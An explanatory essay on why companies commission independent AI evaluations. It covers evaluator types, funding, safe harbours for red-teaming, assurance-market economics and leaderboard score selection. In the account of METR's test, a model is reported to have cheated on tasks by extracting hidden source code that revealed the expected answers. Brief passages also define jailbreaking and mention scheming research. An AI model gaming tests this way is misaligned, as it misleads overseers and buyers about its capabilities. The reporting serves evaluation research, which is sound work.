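# Why companies commission third-party AI evaluations

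## What an independent AI evaluation is and who pays for it

A third-party AI evaluation is a test or review of an AI system by an organization that neither made the system nor is buying it. The evaluator may be a non-profit research group, a commercial tester, a university or a government institute. The work ranges from running a fixed set of tasks on a model to spending weeks inside a company, reading internal data and interviewing staff. Developers (companies that train AI models or build products on them) request these evaluations, as do companies about to buy those products. The commissioning party is whoever requests the work and sets its scope, and usually also pays for it.

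Outside evaluations of frontier developers (the makers of the most capable general-purpose models) typically happen when the developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The developer controls the terms in both cases.

A third-party evaluation is run by someone other than the seller or the buyer. A software company that tests its own medical note-taking assistant is doing first-party testing. A hospital that tries the assistant on its own records before signing a contract is doing second-party testing. If an outside laboratory runs the trial, the testing is third-party, even when the hospital or the software company pays for it.

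Information asymmetry exists when the seller of a product knows more about its quality than the buyer does. Sellers of good and bad products both have reason to praise them, so the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word to tell good products from bad ones.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility. Outside testing is one imperfect remedy. The paper notes that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to judge risk. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

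### Evaluation, audit, certification and benchmark

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of an AI system. For example, counting how often a customer-service chatbot invents a refund policy is an evaluation, even if there is no agreed pass mark.

An audit checks a company's claims, controls or practices against a stated standard. SB 315, which Illinois passed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

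In certification, an outside body formally states that a product or company meets a standard. For example, a company can obtain a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its internal procedures for handling AI. Kalkar and colleagues note that an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Because such a certificate covers the company's procedures, a buyer who wants to know how accurate a particular product is will need other evidence.

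A public benchmark is a shared set of tasks for comparing models. An example is Stanford University's HELM, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists among third-party efforts. "Assurance" is the umbrella term for evaluations, audits and certificates that give others reason to trust a system.

People often say "audit" when they mean "evaluation", and the difference matters most for frontier models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and the field has no settled way to measure that risk. Brundage and colleagues are keener on auditing, but they too say that it requires meaningful standards. They and Cotra disagree largely about whether auditors should start now and refine the standards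 as they go, or wait until evaluators have published enough evidence for standards to form.

### What developers use outside evaluators for

In its technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies three functions of third-party work: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own testing. The outsider can re-run selected tests, especially those with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold. This can expose coding errors, or scores that shift when someone rewords a prompt slightly, but the outsider needs a near-identical version of the model and the original prompts and scoring rules. A cheaper method is to review a test's design without running it. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, may instead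 measure general knowledge of microbiology. A design review can catch that flaw but will miss errors that appear only when the test runs. The outsider can also check the developer's reasoning from its results to its conclusion that a model is safe.

METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, did confirmatory work of this last kind in May, when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. In a later, milder review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

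In robustness work, evaluators test whether a safety claim holds up under different methods. They use their own tasks or attack the model's safeguards as a malicious user might, for instance by pressing it over a long conversation until it stops refusing. A result deserves more trust when independent groups reach it by different methods. The Forum concedes, however, that evaluators' methods vary in quality, that few people have both the testing skills and the subject knowledge, and that the worst attacks may emerge only after release.

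In supplementation, the developer borrows skills or staff it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists who design tests for its internal use. According to the Forum, this work serves more to extend the developer's own capacity than to judge safety claims. Supplementation alone puts no independent check on the developer's conclusions, so a customer who reads that a developer "worked with outside experts" should ask what role those experts played.

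### Who does the testing

Specialist research groups, many of them non-profit, do much of the published work on frontier models. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. SecureBio works on biological risks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

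Commercial testers sell evaluation as a service. One of them is Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation. Kalkar and Chowdhury work there, so they have a stake in the wider market their paper argues for. Accounting and security-audit firms have long experience examining confidential records and controls. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and with penetration testers, whom they hire to break into their systems. Large consultancies have also begun to enter the field. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio.

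Universities contribute benchmarks and test methods. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's CAISI (later CAISSI), test some frontier models before release under agreements with developers. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Governments also have the advantage of access to classified information, which few private groups have. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, weighs this advantage against the expense and the risk that a government that does all the evaluation itself will leave no independent field of evaluators.

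A company looking to commission an evaluation may have fewer options than this range suggests. The Forum says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people that overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff.

### Who pays, and what they tend to want

Developers pay to find faults before their customers do and to get a result they can show to customers and investors, which economists call a signal of quality. They also want to protect their secrets. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it lets outside evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. A common worry is that an evaluator who depends on repeat business has a reason to please the client.

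Buyers have a narrower question, which is whether the product works in their own setting. The answer can differ between uses of the same model. Kalkar and colleagues describe a company that uses one model both to screen job applicants and to draft emails, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. Buyers are poorly placed to commission thorough evaluations because they rarely have the developer's information about how the model was built and tested.

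Governments pay for evidence about harms to the public, including harms that no single buyer has reason to investigate. The European AI Office, for example, has a contract with METR for technical help assessing loss-of-control risks.

Philanthropic funders tend to want knowledge that everyone can use. In October 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in general support to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. METR is also funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it evaluates. Donations can thus replace developers' fees, but evaluators still depend on developers to grant them access to models.

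The party that pays for an evaluation doesn't have to choose the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm and appoint the reviewer itself, at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar separation for AI, using a fund that does not exist yet. Companies would pay compulsory fees into the fund, and its administrator would assign the evaluators.

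### Testing that nobody commissioned

Anyone with an account can test an AI product without asking its developer. A journalist might check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or an academic might try to get around an image generator's filters. Because the developer doesn't choose the questions or edit the findings, this work can cover subjects that a commissioned evaluation leaves out.

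An independent evaluation depends first on access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who may use their models and in what form. Many rigorous audits need more than "black-box" access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

Independent evaluation also depends on legal protection. For *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and their co-authors reviewed the policies of seven major AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. Terms of service often prohibited techniques that safety testing requires, such as jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Researchers who used these techniques anyway risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a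 brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, summarizes these findings.

The brief proposes a safe harbour, meaning a commitment not to ban or sue researchers for testing in good faith. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protection through company promises, established norms for reporting flaws and safeguards from the US Department of Justice. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for the same protection in AI in an open letter in March 2024.

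*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also favours safe harbours, though its endorsement is not fully independent because Rishi Bommasani is also an author of the Stanford brief. Brundage and colleagues say protection should depend on the tester following established good practice. Otherwise, a safe harbour could leave nobody liable for real damage. The review of the seven developers dates from 2024, and individual companies may have changed their policies since. Even a generous safe harbour would only protect researchers from legal action, not give them access to a model's internals.

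### One engagement from start to finish

In one commissioned test of a frontier model, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). METR generally sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, as it described in February (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the working text it produces before answering. It also provided a technical setup guide and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

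METR then ran its own suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

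METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided. METR had begun the robustness test with its own methods, but its conclusion relied partly on the developer's figures.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report before it was published on 26 June 2026. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also told readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

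METR's work at Anthropic later that year went deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent just over eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Readers could see METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but could not inspect most of the best evidence for it.

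## Deciding what the evaluation is for

METR's engagements with OpenAI and Anthropic concerned some of the world's most advanced models, but most companies that commission an evaluation have more ordinary products and reasons. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators, gives an early account of those reasons. The DRCF's members interviewed firms that sell AI assurance and asked why clients use them. Many of the firms named reputation as their customers' main reason. They also saw regulation becoming a more common reason, especially foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias in AI. They were not yet ready to offer assurance under the UK's regimes for online safety and digital markets.

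The DRCF does not state how many firms it interviewed, and all of them described their customers' motives second-hand. A provider hears the reasons a client gives when buying, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded the client's board. The same firms also said regulators could help by driving demand for assurance, which would bring the firms business. Most of the evidence on why companies commission evaluations has the same weakness, since it records stated motives, often as reported by people who sell assurance.

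*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), another UK government study, similarly reports that most users of assurance want to limit risks to their reputation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, published the study.

Reputation is a vague purpose, however, because different audiences want different proof. DSIT also held focus groups with 35 members of the public, who tended to judge technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. They wanted details only for high-risk uses, and they did not trust assurance that came solely from a profit-seeking developer. A corporate buyer's technical staff may care little about a mark and want error rates. If a company hasn't decided which audience it needs to convince, it could pay for a mark that its customers ignore.

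### Why few companies commission one

Demand for outside assurance is low, according to *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, published in March 2026 by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. The report is part of a series produced with Resaro, a firm that tests AI systems. It names three drivers of demand: regulation, which may require an outside check; liability, because a company may fear a lawsuit; and market expectations, because customers may expect proof of testing.

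*What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026) argues that none of the three is yet strong enough. Wahl works for Armilla, which sells AI insurance and whose head of distribution took part in the workshop behind the report. Wahl writes that many companies outside finance and healthcare don't understand well what their AI systems could get wrong, and that some that do understand the risk don't know outside assurance exists. Others are waiting for the law to settle before they spend money. Developers worry about showing models and documents to outsiders, and they have their own testing teams. Pratt gives a similar list in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?*, on Partnership on AI's blog.

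Explaining low demand by companies' ignorance suits people who sell assurance, since it implies that better-informed companies would buy more. Some companies may have looked at the available services and decided they aren't worth the price. Partnership on AI itself expects demand to grow as the quality of assurance improves. DSIT found no system in the UK for checking that assurance services work, and cited a World Privacy Forum review that found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics.

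Even a well-informed company with access to a good evaluator might buy too little evaluation. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* lists "positive externalities", benefits that go to people who don't pay for them, among four barriers in the market. Suppose an evaluation costs a company £80,000, saves it £50,000 in expected repairs and lost sales, and spares its customers £60,000 in harm. The total benefit is £110,000, but the company is £30,000 worse off for commissioning it. Liability can create demand for evaluations without any rule that requires testing. If the law made this company pay for at least half of its customers' losses, the evaluation would cover its cost.

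In March 2026 Partnership on AI held a workshop on assurance at a standards summit in Glasgow, where 52% of attendees called low demand for assurance one of the field's biggest gaps. Of the 76 who chose among remedies, 46% picked legislation and 41% picked greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and systems for reporting incidents. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems. Pratt describes the attendees as assurance experts, researchers, policymakers and practitioners, so the vote is weak evidence of what buyers want.

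### What the UK market figures measure

In November 2024 DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK. They employed 12,572 people and had a gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it) of £1.01 billion. The consultancy Frontier Economics carried out the economic analysis. For the wider study, DSIT commissioned an online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviews with 30 senior leaders.

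Third-party evaluation is only part of that £1.01 billion. Just 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The services include advice and training as well as tests. The number of firms depends heavily on the definition. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) refers to 524 companies in the market in one passage and to 161 "UK-based assurance firms" in another.

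Frontier Economics calculated that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the pace of the previous five years. From the 2024 figure, that requires growth of about 18% a year. The roadmap's higher forecast is £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption, which requires growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the gross value added of the whole UK AI sector at £11.8 billion in 2024. The sector had doubled in a year, so the higher forecast isn't absurd, but it is weak evidence of how many companies will want an outside test. DSIT's estimate of unmet demand also ranges widely, from £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion.

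In the roadmap, DSIT promised a consortium to build an assurance profession, a skills framework, a map of the information that assurers need from clients, and an £11 million innovation fund that would open for applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced a Centre for AI Measurement to deliver the fund's objectives. The contract notice on Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site, lists the contract's value as £10.5 million before tax, close to the size of the whole fund.

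The consortium followed in June, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year, including a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process, the skills framework and requirements on access to information. Work on the code, the framework and the information map was still under way in September, according to *One year on* (2026) by techUK, the trade body that leads the consortium's industry advisory group. The group's September agenda still included what the innovation fund should prioritise.

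By then a new prime minister had decided to abolish DSIT, as Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. In July, the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) set out how other departments would take over DSIT's functions. The minister who launched the consortium kept responsibility for AI and gained a place at cabinet meetings, so the work may well continue. For now, a company choosing an evaluator has no finished professional code or register to consult.

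### Reasons that get less notice

**Finding faults.** An obvious reason to test a product is to find out what is wrong with it, but providers give this reason less prominence than reputation. The two overlap, because the business leaders DSIT consulted worried mostly about physical, economic and psychological harm, which can damage a company's reputation. A company that wants to find faults has to test early enough to fix them, but some of the DRCF's interviewees said that clients put delivery ahead of review because assurance might delay a launch.

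Assurers told Partnership on AI that most of their work takes place before deployment, and that clients request monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Many faults appear only when real customers use a product, so a company that mainly wanted to find faults would presumably want some monitoring. The low demand fits better with companies wanting a result to show at launch, although they may be monitoring their products themselves.

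**Legal defence.** If an AI product harms someone, its maker may need to show that it took reasonable care. An outside evaluation from before the incident could help, provided the company acted on it. If the evaluation described the fault and the company didn't fix it, the report could help the claimant instead. A similar fear has affected cybersecurity, where the threat of lawsuits made companies reluctant to share information about data breaches, according to Lukasz Szpruch (techUK, 2026).

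California's Senate Bill 813 proposed giving developers more certain protection by exempting them from civil liability for harm if independent panels had reviewed and approved their models. Wahl recounts that Partnership on AI recognized the incentive this would create but questioned whether a blanket exemption would share risk fairly between developers and the public, given how immature evaluation science is.

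**Insurance.** An insurer bases its premium on the losses it expects. If an independent evaluation shows that a system seldom fails, the insurer can charge less, which gives the company a reason to commission one. The insurer's claims records could help evaluators learn which failures cost most. Partnership on AI calls this a "virtuous circle", and it has precedents. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how, when electricity brought new fire hazards, insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the risks, develop standards and certify products.

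Partnership on AI expects the circle to develop partly by itself and thinks insurers and policymakers can speed it up. It will take time, however, because insurers can't price AI risk until they can measure it reliably, and assurance still lacks the methods to do that. Insurance also mainly covers legal liability, which leaves out many of the harms AI can cause. Wahl writes that most existing policies are "silent" on AI, meaning they don't mention it. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, reports that some large insurers have begun to exclude AI risks and that start-ups are competing to cover them. Wahl and Trout both work for companies that stand to gain if insurance becomes a standard part of AI safety.

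Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent than electrical safety. People had hoped it would push companies to improve their security. According to Szpruch, insurers found security hard to assess thoroughly and fell back on superficial surveys, and companies often chose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. AI insurers could face the same pressure, since a competitor can offer cover without requiring a test.

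A company with this purpose should therefore ask its insurer what evidence would change the price. Suppose it pays £150,000 a year for cover, and the insurer offers 10% off in return for an evaluation that costs £45,000. The discount saves £15,000 a year, so the evaluation takes three years to pay for itself. If the product changes and the insurer asks for a new evaluation after one year, the discount will never cover the cost.

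Investors now require evidence of assurance as part of due diligence, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The article adds that insurers consider assurance when deciding on cover and that purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and techUK's members include firms that sell assurance. The claim about investors is plausible, since they may want to know whether a product works outside a demonstration, but the article doesn't establish how often they ask for this evidence or whether it affects their decisions.

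**Internal disputes.** BCS observes that no single rule determines who is responsible for AI assurance in an organisation. Risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams often share the job, and they can disagree. The head of sales may also want to launch a product that the head of risk considers unsafe. An outside test can settle the dispute if both agree beforehand what result would stop the launch. Without that agreement, whoever loses can attack the method afterwards. There is little public evidence for this motive because companies rarely publish their internal arguments.

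### Matching the test to the purpose

Each purpose calls for a different design. The pairings below are matters of reasoning rather than survey findings.

| Purpose | Who must be convinced | What the evaluator tests | Who sees the result | When it is needed | What would make it useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win customers | Buyers' technical and purchasing staff | Performance on work like the buyers' own | Prospective buyers, perhaps the public | Before sales talks | It covers another use or an old version |
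| Choose a product | The buyer's own managers | Rival products under the same conditions | The buyer | Before signing | Each product had different conditions |
| Find faults | The product team | Likely weak points, including deliberate attacks | The developer, in full detail | While there is time for repairs | It arrives when the launch can't move |
| Meet a legal duty | A regulator | Whatever the law specifies | The regulator, sometimes the public | By the legal deadline | It uses the wrong standard |
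| Prepare a legal defence | A court | Foreseeable harms and the safeguards against them | The company and its lawyers, later perhaps a court | Before any harm occurs | The company ignored the findings |
| Get insurance | The insurer | How often failures occur and what they cost | The insurer | Before a quote or renewal | The insurer doesn't use it to set terms |
| Answer investors | Investors and their advisers | The company's main technical claims | Investors, in confidence | During due diligence | It only repeats the sales demonstration |
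| Settle an internal dispute | Both sides of the dispute | The exact point they disagree on | Whoever makes the decision | Before the decision | Nobody agreed on a threshold first |

A company often has two of these purposes at once, and they can conflict. An evaluator hired to find faults should list every one it finds, while a sales team would prefer a short report with few faults. The company can ask for a detailed private report and a public summary, but customers have reason to doubt the summary if the company can choose which findings go into it.

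Larkfield, an invented company, makes software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. An interested housing association asks whether anyone independent has checked the product. Larkfield's managers decide they need something for their reputation, so they spend £40,000 and three months on an audit of the company's AI policies and receive a certificate.

A company can easily commission the wrong kind of evaluation. In DSIT's survey, 94% of respondents were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. The DRCF found that smaller assurance providers often offer a hands-off review of governance, while larger ones are more likely to offer a full technical audit. A small company that asks a small provider for "an AI audit" may well get a governance review rather than a technical audit.

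The association's repairs manager then asks how often the software ranks an urgent problem, such as a gas leak, as routine, which the certificate doesn't cover. She would accept a miss rate of at most 2%, and a useful test would have started from that number. Suppose an evaluator runs the software on old requests labelled by experienced surveyors, and it catches all 100 of the urgent ones. With no misses, a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three" puts the upper limit for the true miss rate, with 95% confidence, at about three divided by the number of cases. Here that is 3%, so even a perfect score on 100 cases isn't enough. The evaluator would need about 150 urgent requests without a miss, or about 240 with a single miss. If one request in twenty is urgent, finding 150 urgent ones means collecting about 3,000 requests.

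If Larkfield had wanted to find faults, this larger test would also have been a poor purchase, because a sample of ordinary requests will contain few unusual ones, such as a long complaint about a fence that mentions a smell of gas in its last line. An evaluator looking for faults would write dozens of messages like that. The software might fail on a third of them, and that result would help Larkfield's engineers but mislead the housing association about how the product performs on a normal day.

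## Using an outside result to win customers

The housing association could not tell how often Larkfield's software misses a gas leak. Economists have studied this kind of information asymmetry since 1970 and have modeled when a seller gains from paying for an outside test.

### Why a seller would pay for a test

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars as his example. Owners know whether their car is good, but buyers know only the average quality. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so the price falls and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

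Akerlof also gave a numerical example in which the whole market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same happens at every other price, so no car is sold.

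He listed several remedies. Guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licences show that a worker has reached a certain level of skill. An outside AI evaluation resembles a licence, but a vendor can use the other remedies too. Larkfield could promise a refund whenever the miss rate exceeded 2%, which might persuade the housing association more cheaply than a report, provided the two could agree on how to count misses.

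Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains when a costly step can prove quality. In his model, some workers produce 1 and others 2, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets the education spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would earn without it. A less productive worker would spend 1.5 and keep only 0.5, so they go without. Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in the model.

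A signal of quality works when it is harder for weak sellers to send than for strong ones. An evaluator's fee is the same for good and bad products, so paying it proves little about quality. Weak vendors have most reason to fear a bad public result, so they would avoid promising in advance to publish whatever the evaluator finds. A vendor that makes this promise therefore sends a stronger signal, but most of that signal is lost if the vendor can withhold a bad result.

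Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, considered sellers who can prove their quality. The best seller does so, because buyers would otherwise take it for an average one. The remaining sellers are now worse on average, so the best of them discloses too. This continues until buyers take silence as a sign of low quality. Economists call this unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler, who study certifiers, trace the argument to these papers and two earlier ones. The outcome is nearly the reverse of Akerlof's, because his car owners could not prove what they knew. A third-party test can supply that proof, but how far the unravelling goes depends on what the test costs.

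### Four vendors and the cost of a test

Suppose four vendors sell similar AI assistants whose true quality is 90, 80, 70 and 60. Buyers know these four numbers but not which vendor has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A test reveals a vendor's exact quality to everyone. If no vendor takes one, each receives the average, 75.

If a test costs 4, the 90 vendor can collect 90 and keep 86, which is more than the 75 it would get untested, so it takes the test. The three untested vendors average 70, and buyers lower their offer to match. The 80 vendor can keep 76 with a test or 70 without one, so it takes the test too. The last two average 65, and the 70 vendor would keep 66 with a test, so testing is just worthwhile. The 60 vendor, now the only one untested, will receive 60 with or without a test, so it doesn't pay for one.

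If the test costs 8, the 90 vendor takes it because it would keep 82 with a test and 75 without. The 80 vendor then takes it too, because it would keep 72 with a test and 70 without. The process stops at the 70 vendor, which would keep 62 with a test and 65 without. If the test costs 12, only the 90 vendor takes it, keeping 78 instead of 75, because the 80 vendor would keep 68 with a test and 70 without. If the test costs more than 15, no vendor takes it.

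| Vendor's quality | Keeps if nobody tests | Keeps if a test costs 4 | Keeps if a test costs 8 | Keeps if a test costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75 | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| 80 | 75 | 76 | 72 | 70 (untested) |
| 70 | 75 | 66 | 65 (untested) | 70 (untested) |
| 60 | 75 | 60 (untested) | 65 (untested) | 70 (untested) |
| All four together | 300 | 288 | 284 | 288 |

Buyers pay 300 in total in every case, so testing moves money from worse vendors to better ones, and the vendors pay the fees. Society gains only if the results help buyers choose more suitable products or push vendors to improve. If a test costs 8, the 80 vendor ends up with 72, less than the 75 it would get if nobody tested. It still pays for the test because, once the 90 vendor has published, it would earn even less by not publishing a result of its own. Some companies may commission evaluations for this defensive reason.

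The result also depends on what buyers initially believe. If they assumed from the start that any untested vendor was the worst one, the 70 vendor would also take the test, because at a cost of 8 it would keep 62 with the test and 60 without it.

### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The example assumes that the tester publishes exact scores, but a profit-maximising tester may prefer not to. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum. The certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

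For example, suppose a certifier offers the four vendors, for 14 each, a certificate that their product scores at least 60, and buyers assume that any product without one is the worst. All four vendors qualify, so a certified vendor receives the average, 75, and keeps 61 after the fee. Without the certificate it would receive 60, so all four buy one. The certifier collects 56, and buyers learn nothing about which vendor is better.

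If the certifier published exact scores for the same fee, only the 90 and 80 vendors would pay, and it would collect 28. Lowering the fee to 9 would also attract the 70 vendor but bring in only 27. The uninformative certificate earns twice as much, mostly at the expense of the 90 vendor. A rival certifier could attract that vendor by offering an exact score, and Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

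Some real certifiers behave much like the one in the model. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratory, a product-safety certifier, typically keeps exact test results confidential and issues a pass/fail label. Similarly, America's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its expected energy cost. Certifiers may choose pass/fail labels because they are more profitable, or because shoppers find them easier to use.

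Lizzeri's model takes quality as fixed. If vendors choose how much effort to put into a product, a certificate that everyone receives gives them no reason to try harder. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier must reveal some information to create that incentive. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier leads sellers to offer better products, though not as good as they would be if buyers could see quality for themselves.

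An AI company that expects to score well above a pass mark has reason to choose an evaluator who will publish the score, while a company that expects to pass narrowly will prefer a certificate that shows only that it passed. Buyers can keep this in mind when a vendor offers them a certificate.

### Where AI departs from the models

Unravelling requires buyers to notice a missing result and think less of the vendor for it. AI has so many benchmarks that few buyers could say which ones a vendor left out. Members of the public who judge technology by familiar brands, as participants in DSIT's focus groups did, are unlikely to check for missing results.

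Suppose half the buyers in the example ignore missing results and pay 75 for any untested product. With a test cost of 4, the 70 vendor would now average 70 by staying silent, because half its buyers pay 75 and half pay 65. A test would leave it with 66, so it no longer takes one, though the two best vendors still do.

One assistant may also write good code but poor contracts, while another does the opposite, so both vendors can truthfully advertise a first place. A product can also come first by luck. If four equally good products took 20 separate tests, each would come first in about five of them by chance.

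AI products change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about eleven weeks later. A score for the old model is some evidence about the new one, but a careful buyer will want to know which version the evaluator tested.

Unravelling models also assume that a seller has one true result to show or hide, but an AI company can test many versions many times and publish whichever result it likes best.

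### Publishing only the best score

Suppose a company privately enters ten versions of a model in a test, and all ten have a true quality of 80. The test has a standard error of 2 points, so about two-thirds of scores fall within 2 points of the truth. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will be, by chance, an average of 1.54 standard errors above the truth. A company that publishes only that score will therefore report about 83 instead of 80.

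Publishing the best score from two entries raises it by about 1.1 points on average, and publishing the best from 27 raises it by about 4. The model really achieved each published score, so a buyer who checks it against the test records will find nothing wrong. Running the chosen version again on fresh tasks corrects the inflation and brings its expected score back to 80.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that companies could do this on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of AI models. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. The study examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025.

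The site had an undisclosed policy of letting some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for image-reading models. Google tested 10 on the main ranking during the same months. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between, even though the 17-point gap was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. They then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

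How much a company gains from many entries is less certain. Singh and colleagues report in one passage that simulated testing of 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, but in another they give about 50 points for 20 versions. If the margins in their live experiment are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and luck alone would raise the best score among ten identical entries by about 15 points. Gains of 50 or 100 points would need real differences between the versions.

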